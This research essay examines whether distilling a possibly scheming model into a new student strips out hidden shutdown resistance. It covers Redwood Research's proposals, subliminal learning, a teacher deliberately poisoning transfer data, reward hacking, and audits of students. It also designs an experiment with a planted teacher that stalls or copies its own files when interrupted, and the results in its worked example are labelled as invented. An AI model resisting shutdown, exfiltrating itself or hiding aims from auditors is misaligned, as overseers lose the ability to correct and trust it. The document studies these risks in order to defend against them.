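Some evidence suggests that good behaviour spreads widely. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took models that had learned to give harmful replies and fine-tuned them on harmless replies to a single type of request in a single field, such as financial tutoring. Most of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero everywhere, whichever type of request had caused it. But this may only have restored the models' earlier good behaviour, as with the aligned teachers, and a fresh student has no earlier good behaviour to restore.

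The evidence on bad behaviour is less encouraging about how far a newly learned trait spreads. Harmful behaviour spread less easily between kinds of task than between subjects. In the artificial tasks, where the researchers could control how similar the task and the subject were, switching to a different task greatly reduced the spread even when the subject stayed similar. If deference follows the same pattern, a student that learned to stop during conversations might not stop during a long programming job, even on a familiar subject. In that case, the company should vary the kind of task in its transfer data more than the subject.

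More hopefully, the unlearning researchers have suggested that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that post-training selects one of them. Distilling the finished assistant might then pass on mainly the selected character. A student that had learned the character of a cooperative assistant might defer even in situations that no example covered. The researchers offered this as an idea for future work. They also thought visible good behaviour would probably transfer, but were much less sure about properties such as whether a model is scheming.

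### Where the comparison with Korean breaks down

Korean takes a lot of information to learn, so small leaks from the teacher do little harm. But a capable student already has the skills it would need to resist, and a leak far too small to teach it Korean could make it inclined to use them.

Korean also has a neutral output, the uniform probabilities that MaxEnt aims for. A shutdown request has no such output, because the teacher has to respond somehow and the student is supposed to learn that response. The company could make the teacher's probabilities uniform on those conversations, but that would remove the deference along with the resistance.

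Finally, knowledge of Korean does not influence the data to preserve itself, but a scheming teacher might write transfer data designed to pass its aims on to the student, perhaps without including any obviously bad action. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* treats deliberate poisoning of this kind as one of the main ways distillation could fail to remove misalignment. This possibility also weakens the idea that the best deceiver makes the best teacher, since a model skilled enough never to slip might also be skilled enough to hide a signal in the data.

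### Choosing what the student sees

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they might be misaligned. Its post considers a developer whose powerful model may be working against the developer. The developer trains a weaker model, possibly one with random weights, to imitate the powerful model's work. The developer should choose a starting model it is confident isn't seriously misaligned.

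This could help because the developer controls the transfer data. When it trained the powerful model, it had to use whatever text and tasks produced the best performance, even if some of them also taught bad habits. That model can then generate demonstrations on almost any task, so the developer can choose tasks that show the needed abilities without the habits.

Redwood Research's example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. Suppose a model could become capable only by training on tasks where it often cheated, and that the cheating led it to scheme against the developer in general. The developer could fine-tune the model to work honestly on a limited set of tasks, filter any remaining cheating out of its work on them, and distil the rest into a student. The original model might still scheme after the fine-tuning. But if cheating caused the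 scheming, a student that never learned to cheat might not develop it.

The company could do something similar. Suppose its model learned to copy its own files during tasks that rewarded finishing no matter what. The company could distil only the model's work on tasks that the company would be happy to see interrupted. This would help if the bad tendency came from something specific in the original training that the company can leave out.

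The choice of student is harder. For a model that gained its abilities through reinforcement learning, Redwood Research suggests distilling them back into the original base model, which takes far less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning. It thinks that base models not much more powerful than those available in 2025 are unlikely to be coherently misaligned. But this student shares its base with the teacher, and in the subliminal-learning experiments hidden traits passed most easily to such students. Starting from random weights would reduce that risk but take much more compute. Redwood Research expected distillation to take less compute than pretraining, but was unsure whether a developer could recreate a base model as good as GPT-4.5 with a fifth of its training compute.

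It also describes a more speculative benefit. A student that imitates a schemer might behave like a mixture of many possible agents rather than a single, consistent schemer. These agents would all match the teacher on the transfer data but differ elsewhere. Some would have poor strategies, so the developer would have a better chance of catching them. But the student might also predict the teacher so accurately that it reproduces the teacher's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, including a rare plan that the teacher never carried out in the data.

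Even if nothing in the transfer data looks bad, Redwood Research thinks it quite plausible that the data reveals enough about the teacher for training to give the student a similar internal structure. Subliminal learning raises a similar worry, and starting from fresh weights doesn't rule it out. It may also be that training any very capable model to perform well tends to produce a schemer. In that case the student would become one for the same reason the teacher did, and Redwood Research calls the situation close to hopeless.

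Critics of the unlearning work have raised a doubt that also applies here. If suppression is shallow, testing whether a model will help build a weapon doesn't show a developer how the model behaves on all the pretraining text that bears on weapons. The problem is even harder for the company, which can check whether its model stops when asked but can't list the ordinary sentences in which a reluctance to stop might change the next word.

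The knowledge a model needs to resist oversight may be easier to control than its disposition to resist. The model might need to know how its developer monitors it, where records are kept or what a typical test looks like. These are facts, so the evidence on unlearning applies to them fairly directly. Redwood Research suggests choosing transfer data that contains very little about AI. A capable student might still work out some of these facts, and the teacher's behavior might reveal some of them. But Lee's co-authors argue that working them out would take longer and more explicit reasoning, which would give the developer a chance to notice.

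The student will probably need some reinforcement learning after distillation, and this could bring the resistance back. To prepare for this, Redwood Research proposes distilling the student on both the powerful model's work, labelled as coming from a potentially misaligned author, and a weaker, trusted model's work, labelled as coming from a fully aligned author. The developer would then do the reinforcement learning under the trusted label, hoping that the student would become more capable while keeping the trusted model's character. Redwood Research is unsure whether this would work, because reinforcement learning favours whatever performs best, and the most capable behaviour the student has learned to imitate is that of the powerful model, which may be scheming.

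## How could a distilled model be tested for hidden resistance?

Researchers could test directly whether hidden resistance can reach a network with fresh weights by taking a teacher with a planted disposition, like those of Tang and colleagues, and distilling it into random weights, as Lee and colleagues did. The design described here is a proposal, and the results in its worked example are invented.

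A developer would rather screen the transfer data than train dozens of students, but Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found that screening works only in some settings. In a controlled setting where transfer depended on shared initialization, the cosine similarity between the student's first distillation step and the change that fine-tuning had made to the teacher's weights predicted transfer (ρ ≈ 0.95). Pretrained language models were harder to screen. One trait Madl tested was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which is fairly closely related to deference. Even with words of agreement and correction masked from the loss, about 63% of the teacher's effect passed to the students, and four audits failed to detect the transfer.

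### A teacher with a known resistance

The researchers make two copies of one base model. They fine-tune the first on records of jobs in which an engineer interrupts a model and it argues about a shutdown, stalls, or copies its files elsewhere. The second copy, the *placebo teacher*, trains on the same records cut off just before the interruption, so it learns the same style of work without the resistance. Both copies then go through the same deference training, several thousand conversations in which the model stops when asked.

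The placebo is a fairer baseline than an untrained model because distillation itself changes the student. In Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments, students of placebo teachers got worse at predicting ordinary text by about as much as students of biased teachers did.

The researchers should check both teachers before distillation. The two should do equally well on ordinary shutdown tests, because otherwise the resistance isn't hidden. After a little fine-tuning on evasive transcripts, the resistant teacher should relapse clearly faster than the placebo teacher. If it doesn't, either the deference training removed the resistance or the test can't detect it, and the students' results couldn't be interpreted.

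It would also help to give the resistance an arbitrary detail that there is no reason to expect in any other model. For example, whenever the resistant teacher copies its files, it could put them in a folder named after a river. A full study would need one set of teachers that resist only under rare conditions and another with a general reluctance.

### Three students and four kinds of training

Each teacher has three kinds of student: one that starts from the teacher's own base model, one from a different pretrained model, and one from fresh weights. The different pretrained model needs the teacher's tokenizer to learn from soft labels, and retrained versions of Pythia would work.

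The teacher writes all the transfer text, and a filter deletes any visible resistance. Hard-label students learn from this text alone, while soft-label students also learn from the teacher's probabilities, so any difference between the two groups comes from the probabilities. Half of the students train on text that includes interruptions, corrections and handovers, and the other half train on text without them. The second half will learn little deference, so the researchers should compare each student only with the placebo student that had the same training.

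That makes twelve conditions, each with its own controls. Within each comparison, all three kinds of student should see the same text. A fresh student needs billions of tokens of varied text. A pretrained student could manage with far less, but if variety helps traits pass to the student, training it on less text would make the comparison unfair. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, training on 1,000 examples 16 times, instead of 16,000 examples once, cut an animal preference in the students from 34% to 2%. With soft labels, though, Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

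### Measuring behaviour and relapse

The simplest measurement is how often each student resists in new oversight scenarios. Some scenarios should be conversations, and others should be tasks with tools, where the model can act. The test needs many scenarios. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a preliminary run with about 25 test items for each trait. After harmful fine-tuning, the model's acceptance of oversight fell by about 16 points, but even a drop that large was statistically borderline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resistance from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 independent scenarios per model.

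The researchers should also compare the probabilities the student gives to a resisting reply and a complying one. This can reveal leanings too weak to change its replies, like the one towards French that Dubiński and colleagues measured.

The other main measurement is relapse. The researchers fine-tune every student on the same evasive transcripts, at several learning rates, and record how many examples each student needs before it resists in half of the scenarios. A student that inherited resistance should need fewer examples than its placebo counterpart.

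### Why a slow relapse means less than it does for Korean

Korean takes millions of tokens to learn, so a network that still has it hidden in its weights can relearn it much faster than one that never knew it. A few dozen examples may be enough to teach any competent model to resist a shutdown, in which case a model with hidden resistance would not learn it much faster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evasive example raises the log-odds of resisting, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.1. The placebo student starts at −6, so it resists in about one in 400 scenarios. The student of the resistant teacher starts at −5, or about one in 150. The placebo student reaches even odds after 60 examples and the other student after 50. The second student has inherited some tendency to resist, but variation between training runs could easily hide a difference of 10 examples.

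Suppression can also slow a relapse without removing anything. The closest evidence comes from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, in which He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Training on 2,000 examples, most with such a hint, raised its cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 honest answers lowered the rate to 5.9%. When they trained the model on 2,000 cheating examples again, the rate rose to only 35.5%.

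So a model that certainly had the habit returned to it more slowly than the original model had learned it, though the comparison is rough because the number of passes through the examples may have differed. With another suppression method, in which the model practises recovering from the middle of a dishonest answer, the rate reached only 21.8%. Thorough deference data could likewise slow a distilled student's relapse. The slow relapse would then reflect how strongly the student learned to comply, and would be little evidence of what else it learned.

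Fine-tuning on unrelated material avoids part of this problem. Maths problems don't teach a model to resist shutdown, so if resistance rises after such training in the resistant teacher's students but not in the placebo students, it was probably there already. He and colleagues trained their suppressed models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in GPT-OSS-20B, but only from 3.9% to 4.5% in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Another GPT-OSS-20B model, made broadly misaligned by training on insecure code, hardly changed. A rise would therefore be good evidence of hidden resistance, but the lack of one would not be good evidence against it.

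Checking for the river folder is a stricter test. The researchers retrain each student on transcripts in which a model argues but never copies files, then give the student a chance to copy its own files. If it chooses a folder named after a river, it must have learned that from its teacher, even if resistance in general is easy to teach. Xiao and colleagues use held-out facts in a similar way. However, a student that never uses the folder could still be resistant, because a detailed habit carries more information than a general reluctance and may not pass to the student even when the reluctance does.

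### A worked example

The table gives invented results for students trained on soft labels and oversight data. Each figure is the median of five models. The figure before the slash is for the resistant teacher or its students, and the figure after it is for the placebo teacher or its students.

| Models | Scenarios in which they resist | Evasive examples needed for relapse | Relapsed faster than every control |
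|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1% / 1% | 12 / 45 | 5 of 5 |
| Same-base students | 4% / 1% | 18 / 44 | 5 of 5 |
| Different-base students | 1% / 1% | 34 / 42 | 3 of 5 |
| Fresh-weights students | 2% / 2% | 60 / 62 | 1 of 5 |

The teachers look identical until they relapse, as the design requires. The same-base students have clearly inherited the resistance. The fresh students need five times as many examples to relapse as the resistant teacher, but the placebo's fresh students are just as slow. Most of the difference therefore comes from the fresh students being less capable networks that learn everything more slowly, rather than from distillation removing the resistance. The useful result is that the two groups of fresh students need nearly the same number of examples, 60 and 62. This rules out only a large effect, since a small one could go undetected with only five students.

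### How many students are enough?

The last column of the table uses the same idea as the count by Tang and colleagues of students that beat every control, but a smaller experiment can calculate the chance level directly. Suppose there are $m$ students of resistant teachers and $n$ placebo students. If the resistance made no difference, the probability that at least $k$ of the $m$ students would beat every placebo student by luck is

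$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{m-i}{m+n-i}$$

With five students on each side, this probability is 0.5 for one student, 0.083 for three and 0.004 for all five. The result for the different-base students in the example is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. With three students on each side, a common number in this field, even a perfect separation would occur by chance with probability 0.05.

Testing twelve conditions also gives twelve chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each used the usual threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Dividing the threshold by twelve gives 0.0042. With five students and five controls, a result can just meet that threshold if all five students beat every control. With eight of each, it would be enough for six students to beat every control.

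These calculations assume the students are independent, so each student needs its own teacher. Five students of a single resistant teacher would show only what that teacher passes on, which might depend on chance details of its fine-tuning. When Tang and colleagues varied how their synthetic documents expressed a preference, they trained five teachers for each version and two students for each teacher. Researchers running the test should also decide in advance when a student is too damaged to count, and apply the same rule to the controls.

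### What each result would show

All the comparisons in this table are with the matching placebo models.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The resistant teacher relapses no faster | Deference training removed the resistance, or the test can't detect it. The students' results are uninformative. |
| All three kinds of student relapse faster | The teacher's outputs carry the resistance, and fresh weights don't keep it out. |
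| Only same-base students relapse faster | Transfer needs closely related weights. A different base or fresh weights would give some protection. |
| Same-base and different-base students relapse faster, but fresh students don't | Pretraining makes a network receptive, or the fresh students had too little training. Longer runs could tell these apart. |
| Students relapse faster only with soft labels | The signal is too faint for that amount of sampled text. More text might still carry it. |
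| Students relapse faster only with oversight data | The teacher's replies to interruptions carry the resistance, so the developer could replace them. |
| Students of both teachers resist equally often | The resistance comes from somewhere else, such as the base model or the transfer text. |
| No student differs from its controls | Nothing large passed. This is reassuring only if the test easily detected the resistance in the teacher. |

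### Questioning a student instead of its teacher

The relapse test needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to find, and a developer may have none if its model hides that behaviour well. Redwood Research suggests distilling the suspect model into a student that is worse at keeping secrets, then questioning the student. Redwood calls the argument for this the *distillation double bind*. If the misalignment passes to the student, the student will probably reveal it, which is evidence about the teacher. If the misalignment doesn't pass, the developer gets a more capable model that it can trust. The plan fails only if the student becomes both misaligned and good at hiding it.

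The developer can make the student more likely to reveal the teacher's hidden aims by choosing the transfer inputs. The teacher's answers to everyday requests may carry traces of its aims but little about how to pass an audit. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tested this with its secret-keeping teachers, 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with planted habits such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The students learned from the teachers' 20 most likely tokens at each position in answers to ordinary requests.

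When the researchers pressed the models to describe their hidden habits, the teachers revealed them in 22% of answers and the students from the same base in 65%. Another model, given three answers from each and no list of candidate habits, identified at least the topic 78% of the time for the students and 38% for the teachers. In a separate run on sampled text, deleting the examples that displayed the habit did not significantly change how often the students revealed it. Some students revealed the habit more often at first and then less as training continued, perhaps because they learned the habit before they learned to deny it. An auditor should therefore question copies saved throughout training.

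False positives are a problem, because a student can confess to a habit its teacher never had. The researchers checked this by distilling a model with no planted habit and scoring the student's answers against all 14 habits. The confession rate stayed at or below 1.5% for 12 of them, but reached 16.5% for the other two, encouraging emotional attachment and self-promotion. The student had already scored 9% and 6.5% on these before distillation, since a model pressed to name a hidden goal often makes one up. Each rate for the distilled student is the highest from 35 checkpoints, with 200 answers at each. If the true rate stayed at 9%, sampling noise alone would push the highest reading to about 13%.

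A model asked for its secret goal may be especially likely to confess falsely to resisting shutdown, because it can draw on many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 models in 100 hide real resistance, and that an audit flags 65% of those and 10% of the others. It would flag about three resistant models and nine or ten harmless ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be false. A placebo student would show how often harmless models confess, but the company can only build one if it has a comparable teacher that it already trusts.

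The audit can also miss problems. Students built on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B confessed in only 18% of answers, less often than the teachers. Teachers that had learned to deny their habits through a different training method almost never confessed, and their students confessed in only 7% of answers. The researchers now recommend distilling a suspect model into its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, a weaker model with the same base. They acknowledge that this checkpoint may already have some of the skills needed to evade an audit.

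As an inexpensive first step, the company could distil its deferential model into the original base model, question the resulting student, and compare its answers with those of a placebo student. If admissions of avoiding shutdown were much more common in the student's answers than in the placebo's, the company would know that the teacher's outputs carry some of the resistance. It could then change the transfer data before paying to train a fresh student.

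### Cost and scale

At the speed Lee and colleagues reached in pretraining their 100-million-parameter model, distilling a model of that size on 2 billion tokens would take 11 to 16 GPU-days, including running the teacher. Pythia became receptive only after training on more text than that, so each student should train on about 8 billion tokens. This would take 43 to 64 GPU-days per student, or 5,100 to 7,700 for all 120 students in the full design.

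The researchers could start with soft labels and oversight data, the combination most likely to pass on the resistance. This test would need 30 students and three to four weeks on 64 GPUs. If no resistance passed to these students, testing the other combinations would be a low priority. Starting each student from a partly damaged copy of the teacher, as UNDO does, would take less compute, but the researchers couldn't tell whether any resistance came from the teacher's outputs or its old weights.

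A model with 100 million parameters can't argue about its own shutdown, so a test at this scale needs a simpler task. The model could work through a log of arithmetic problems that contains an order to stop. Stopping would count as deference and carrying on as resistance. The same-base and different-base comparisons could also use larger models and realistic conversations, since pretrained students take much less compute to train when they don't have to be trained on the same text as a fresh student.

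A small test could show that a hidden disposition can pass into random weights. One clear positive result would be enough, provided the visible traces had been removed from the transfer data. A negative result would be harder to extend to commercial models, which train on far more text and may pick up fainter signals. Researchers could get some idea of whether scale matters by training students on 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens and checking whether the gap between them and the placebo students grows.

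The test would not show what happens when a teacher recognizes tests and deliberately hides its aims. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, none of the models researchers have built to study misalignment does this reliably.
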